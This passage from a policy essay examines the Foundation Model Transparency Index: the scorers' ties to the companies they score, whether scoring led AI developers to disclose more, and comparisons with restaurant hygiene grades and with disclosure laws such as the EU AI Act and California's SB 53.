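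The team responds that people need the facts before they can judge a company's conduct. This is a good argument for publishing the transparency reports, where readers would immediately notice a wage of one cent an hour. It supports the total score less well, because disclosing that wage would earn a point like any other.

### The team's ties to the companies it scores

Readers also have to trust the scorers. Wan and colleagues declare that Stanford has partnerships with Google and IBM, which they say did not affect the results. They also declare that Kevin Klyman, one of the index's lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025, two months before the latest edition appeared. They say that the team had finalised all the scores by then, that Klyman did no further work on the project, and that Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's contributions. Three other authors had worked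 or interned at Google or Meta. One of them, Percy Liang, also co-founded the AI company Together AI, which the team did not score.

Google's score gives little reason to suspect favouritism, since it was almost exactly average and 6 points lower than the year before. IBM, a Stanford partner, came first by 23 points, so its score is harder to judge from the total alone. Anyone can read IBM's published answers and decide whether they meet the standards. But Bommasani, who reviewed Klyman's work, leads the index, so that review was internal.

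## Has being scored made developers disclose more?

Being scored has probably made developers disclose more, mostly because the index team gave them specific questions to answer and people to discuss those questions with. There is much less evidence that fear of a low rank made them disclose more.

A scorecard could increase disclosure in at least three ways: companies might fear ranking low, their staff might reveal more information while talking to the scorers, or buyers and lawmakers might use the results to demand more disclosure. Nobody has separated these effects, because there is no comparison group of similar developers that the index team measured but never publicly scored. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know why a company changed its behaviour, since companies rarely explain and usually have several reasons.

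### Talking to the scorers

The evidence that scoring increased disclosure is strongest for the direct exchanges with developers. In 2024, all 14 developers published previously unpublished information, on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Six disclosed how much computing power they had used, four disclosed how long training took, and four disclosed how much energy training used. AI21 Labs wrote the first model card for its flagship model during the process. Much of the new information appeared in the transparency reports, so the public probably would not have got it that year otherwise.

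In the response phase of the 2025 edition, developers clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.71 points. The rise overstates how much new information developers disclosed, because a developer can also gain a point by correcting a misreading. A few score changes came from the Index team applying its own standards more consistently.

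One indicator covers the measures developers take to prevent theft of their models' weights. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier study of 16 companies that had promised the White House they would protect their weights. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about doing so. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 developers disclosed such measures, some for the first time because the index team had asked. The two counts cover different companies, so comparing them doesn't show how much scoring affected disclosure.

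Developers sometimes don't disclose information because releasing it takes effort, so direct questions probably help. Developers told the team in 2024 that lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives all had to agree before they could release a figure. A precise question with a deadline gives an employee who favours disclosure a reason to collect those approvals. According to Wan and colleagues, some companies set up internal processes for answering the index's questions. The effect doesn't necessarily last, though, since AI21 Labs and OpenAI later withheld some of what they had disclosed in 2024.

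### Fear of a low rank

All eight returning developers raised their scores in 2024, by 19 points on average. Embarrassment over a poor public score could explain the rise, but so could a change in method, because developers wrote their own reports for the first time that year. The six developers new to the index also wrote reports, and they averaged 57.5 points, close to the returning eight's 58.25, even though they had not been scored before.

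Bommasani and colleagues took the idea for this comparison from a study of face recognition systems. In 2017 researchers found that three companies' systems made far more errors on some demographic groups than on others. When researchers tested again a year later, those three had narrowed the gaps considerably, while two systems that nobody had publicly criticised still had large ones. This suggests that the first audit had an effect. The index doesn't show the same pattern, since newcomers did about as well as developers that had already been publicly scored.

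The comparison is rough. The newcomers had all agreed to take part. Developers with open-weight flagships tend to score higher, and three of the six newcomers had one, compared with three of the eight returning developers. The newcomers could also read the 2023 results and may have felt some pressure from them. Still, if being scored in the first round had strongly pushed developers to disclose more, the returning developers should have led by more than three-quarters of a point.

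Participation then halved, from 14 developers in 2024 to 7 in 2025. All 7 had written reports before. One company that declined said it didn't see itself as an AI developer. Another thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses, and a third said its staff were too busy.

Declining can also protect a company from a low rank, because the team scored only six of the companies that wrote no report and left out the other ten. Microsoft, which had scored 62 in 2024, declined in 2025 and received no score. Apple, Nvidia, Adobe, Baidu, Cohere and 01.AI also declined, while Stability AI and Zhipu AI never replied.

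The lowest scorers' behaviour is the clearest evidence against fear as a strong motive. Wan and colleagues name only two of the six developers that hadn't written reports, Anthropic and DeepSeek, as having engaged with the team after receiving their draft scores. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI, which finished in the bottom three places, apparently didn't contest their scores.

### Why developers withhold information

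Google gave the most detailed reasons for secrecy in 2025. It argued that attackers who knew its data sources could plant harmful material in them, and that revealing its costs would expose confidential business information. For environmental figures, it cited the lack of a standard method. It also argued that if it disclosed computing power, a competitor that also knew the model's size, architecture and training data could work out much of its approach. Anthropic's standard explanation was that secrecy protected its competitive advantage and intellectual property.

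A developer competing at the frontier plausibly loses something by publishing its costs and methods. The lack of a standard for measuring energy use is a weaker excuse, because a developer can publish a figure with the method behind it, as Writer did in 2024. Anthropic's explanation is so broad that readers can't tell which of the 

withheld facts are valuable secrets. Both companies did disclose how they protect their weights from theft. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that even developers worried about security can answer at the level of detail the index requires.

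Developers also fear lawsuits, particularly over training data. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors, and a developer that lists its sources may give future plaintiffs evidence. Other developers lack the information because a cloud provider or a business customer holds it.

A few extra points on the index are unlikely to persuade a company to take on a billion-dollar legal risk or reveal a valuable trade secret, but they might persuade a busy company to collect figures that it doesn't mind publishing.

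### Who gains from a high score?

IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three top scorers in 2025, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues grouped developers by whether they offered a consumer app, direct access for programmers, or both. The averages below are calculated from the published scores.

| Business model | Developers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly businesses | AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM, Writer | 68.0 |
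| Both | Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | 30.3 |
| Mainly consumers | Meta, Midjourney | 22.5 |

A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it has reason to ask about the training data and safety tests, while someone planning a holiday with a chatbot probably doesn't. IBM advertises Granite to companies partly by pointing to its governance. In 2024, some developers told the index team that they took part because customers had asked about transparency. This is direct evidence that customers influence whether developers take part, although Bommasani and colleagues don't say how many developers gave this reason.

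All four business-focused developers also wrote their own reports, which tends to raise a score. But Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote theirs too and averaged 36, compared with 68 for the four, so authorship can't explain the whole gap. Amazon is an exception among the four, with only 39 points. Selling to businesses can even weaken the case for public disclosure, because a developer can answer its customers privately. Several companies told the team in 2024 that they shared more with customers than with the public.

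The largest American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on the safety of the most advanced models. They scored between 31 and 46 and ranked between fourth and ninth. They disclosed less than other developers about how they built their models, but slightly more about policies and use. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one.

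Five developers drawn at random from the 13 would fall within six consecutive places only about 3% of the time (41 of 1,287 possible draws). The clustering is therefore unlikely to be pure chance, although the researchers could have grouped the developers in many other ways, and some grouping would probably have looked striking by chance. The companies' motive is harder to establish, because all five run large businesses, employ many lawyers and policy staff, and have expensive models to protect, which could produce middling scores even if nobody there cared about the ranking. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' answers.

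They also differ on individual indicators, despite their similar totals. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon and Google on 82, but Meta matched each of the other four on fewer than 70. Meta's score also fell by 29 points in a year, so the company doesn't seem to have been working to protect its position. When Stanford HAI announced the results, it attributed the differences between developers mainly to each company's priorities rather than to industry-wide incentives. If that is right, the ranking itself has put little pressure on developers.

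### What restaurant grades had that the index lacks

Los Angeles County's restaurant grades are probably the most famous example of a successful scorecard. In January 1998, after a television report showed filthy kitchens, the county began giving each restaurant a hygiene grade card based on an official inspection. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) compared restaurants before and after the change. Inspection scores rose by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's hygiene score made no difference to its revenue, but afterwards a restaurant with an A took in 5% more than one with a B. Jin and Leslie also estimated that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

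Later research cast doubt on the last finding. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital records from five years to 26. (Daniel Ho also sits on the transparency index's advisory board.) They found that a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before grading began, and that illness was already falling from a peak in 1994. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit.

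Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles compared with the rest of the state, but conceded that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not statistically significant. They suggested that the Los Angeles policy might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. The critics answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (2019) that adding just two earlier years of data removed any evidence of an effect.

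Ho and his co-authors did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, so the evidence that the cards changed restaurants' behaviour still stands, though higher scores could partly reflect more lenient inspectors. But even with thousands of restaurants and official records, researchers mistook a regional trend for the effect of a scorecard. Before-and-after comparisons of index scores need at least as much caution, because the index covers only 13 developers and its team changed most of the questions between editions.

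The grade cards had other advantages over the index. Inspectors entered the kitchens, while the index team mostly has to rely on what developers tell it. By the end of 1998, cities containing about 80% of the sample required restaurants to display their cards. AI developers can decline to take part, and they never have to show customers their scores. Compulsion may matter less than the other conditions, because Jin and Leslie found only slightly smaller improvements where display was voluntary. But those restaurants were still inspected, and they may have expected display to become compulsory soon.

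Diners also saw the grade at the door, when they were deciding where to eat. Someone opening a chatbot sees no transparency score, and might not know what to do with one. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (2026), Allison-Hope and Wallace point out that investors, governments, civil society groups and researchers need different information for different decisions, and that one report can't serve them all. (Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that has drafted its own disclosure recommendations, employs Wallace and is a client of Allison-Hope.) The closest equivalent to the diner is a business choosing a supplier, and this is consistent with the high scores of developers that sell to businesses.

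Ranking Digital Rights resembles the index more closely. In 2018 it ranked 26 large technology and telecoms companies on their policies on privacy and free expression. Bommasani and colleagues describe a 2022 study of its effects by Lauren Kogen, who read the project's internal documents and interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. Kogen concluded that the ranking had clearly influenced companies and had given campaigners a useful tool. Interviews can reveal how companies made decisions, though not how much would have changed without the ranking. Researchers could similarly ask AI developers whether an executive approved a disclosure because of the score, a customer or a new law.

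For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of experts to give AI companies letter grades for how well they manage risk. A company that described poor safety practices could earn points for transparency but would deserve a bad grade from the panel. The experts can therefore judge what companies do, but outsiders can't check those judgements as easily as they can check whether a company disclosed something.

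### Disclosure laws

Rishi Bommasani said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that the index team hoped to guide lawmakers as well as companies. Wan and colleagues now state that policymakers incorporated the first edition into the European Union's AI Act and a proposed American law, but they don't identify which provisions came from it.

The EU's law requires developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training data. This requirement took effect in August 2025, and the law set penalties to begin in August 2026. The official template for the summary covers public datasets, web crawling, licensed data, user data and synthetic data, so it overlaps heavily with the index's indicators on data acquisition and partly with those on data properties.

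The claim that the index influenced this requirement is weak. The European Parliament had already backed a public summary of copyrighted training data in June 2023, four months before the first edition. The EU template later influenced the index, because the team deliberately aligned the 2025 edition's indicators with it. Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, also helped write the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the law, but his involvement doesn't show that the scores changed anyone's mind.

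In 2025, developers that had signed the Code (including xAI, which signed only part of it) averaged 11.2 points more than the others. The Code probably didn't cause this gap, because it appeared midway through the scoring. But Wan and colleagues expect the training-data requirement to raise scores in future editions, which would make it even harder to tell whether the index itself had any effect.

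California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) focuses on severe risks from the most advanced models. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce those risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. It therefore overlaps with the indicators on risk thresholds, risk evaluation, safeguards, security of model weights, incident reporting and whistleblowers, but not with those on energy, cost or usage. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

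They trace the law's approach, in which companies disclose their practices and government bodies check the claims, to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. Bommasani was that report's first-listed author, and Wan, Percy Liang and Daniel Ho also contributed. This links the people behind the index to the ideas behind the law, but it doesn't show that the index itself influenced the law. Singer, who makes the connection, was also an author of the California report.

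Members of Congress introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act in December 2023, two months after the first edition of the index. The bill would have directed the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to set rules for disclosing training data, computing power, test results and a model's limitations. These topics overlap with indicators in the index's upstream and model domains. The timing and similar name make it plausible that the index influenced the bill, but Wan and colleagues assert this without giving evidence. The original bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

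Neither the EU's public summary nor SB 53 requires developers to publish how much computing power they used for training, and few do so voluntarily. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that the company wanted to be "extremely transparent". In December, Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler argued that AI companies already track how much computing power they use for training and that governments should make them publish the figure.
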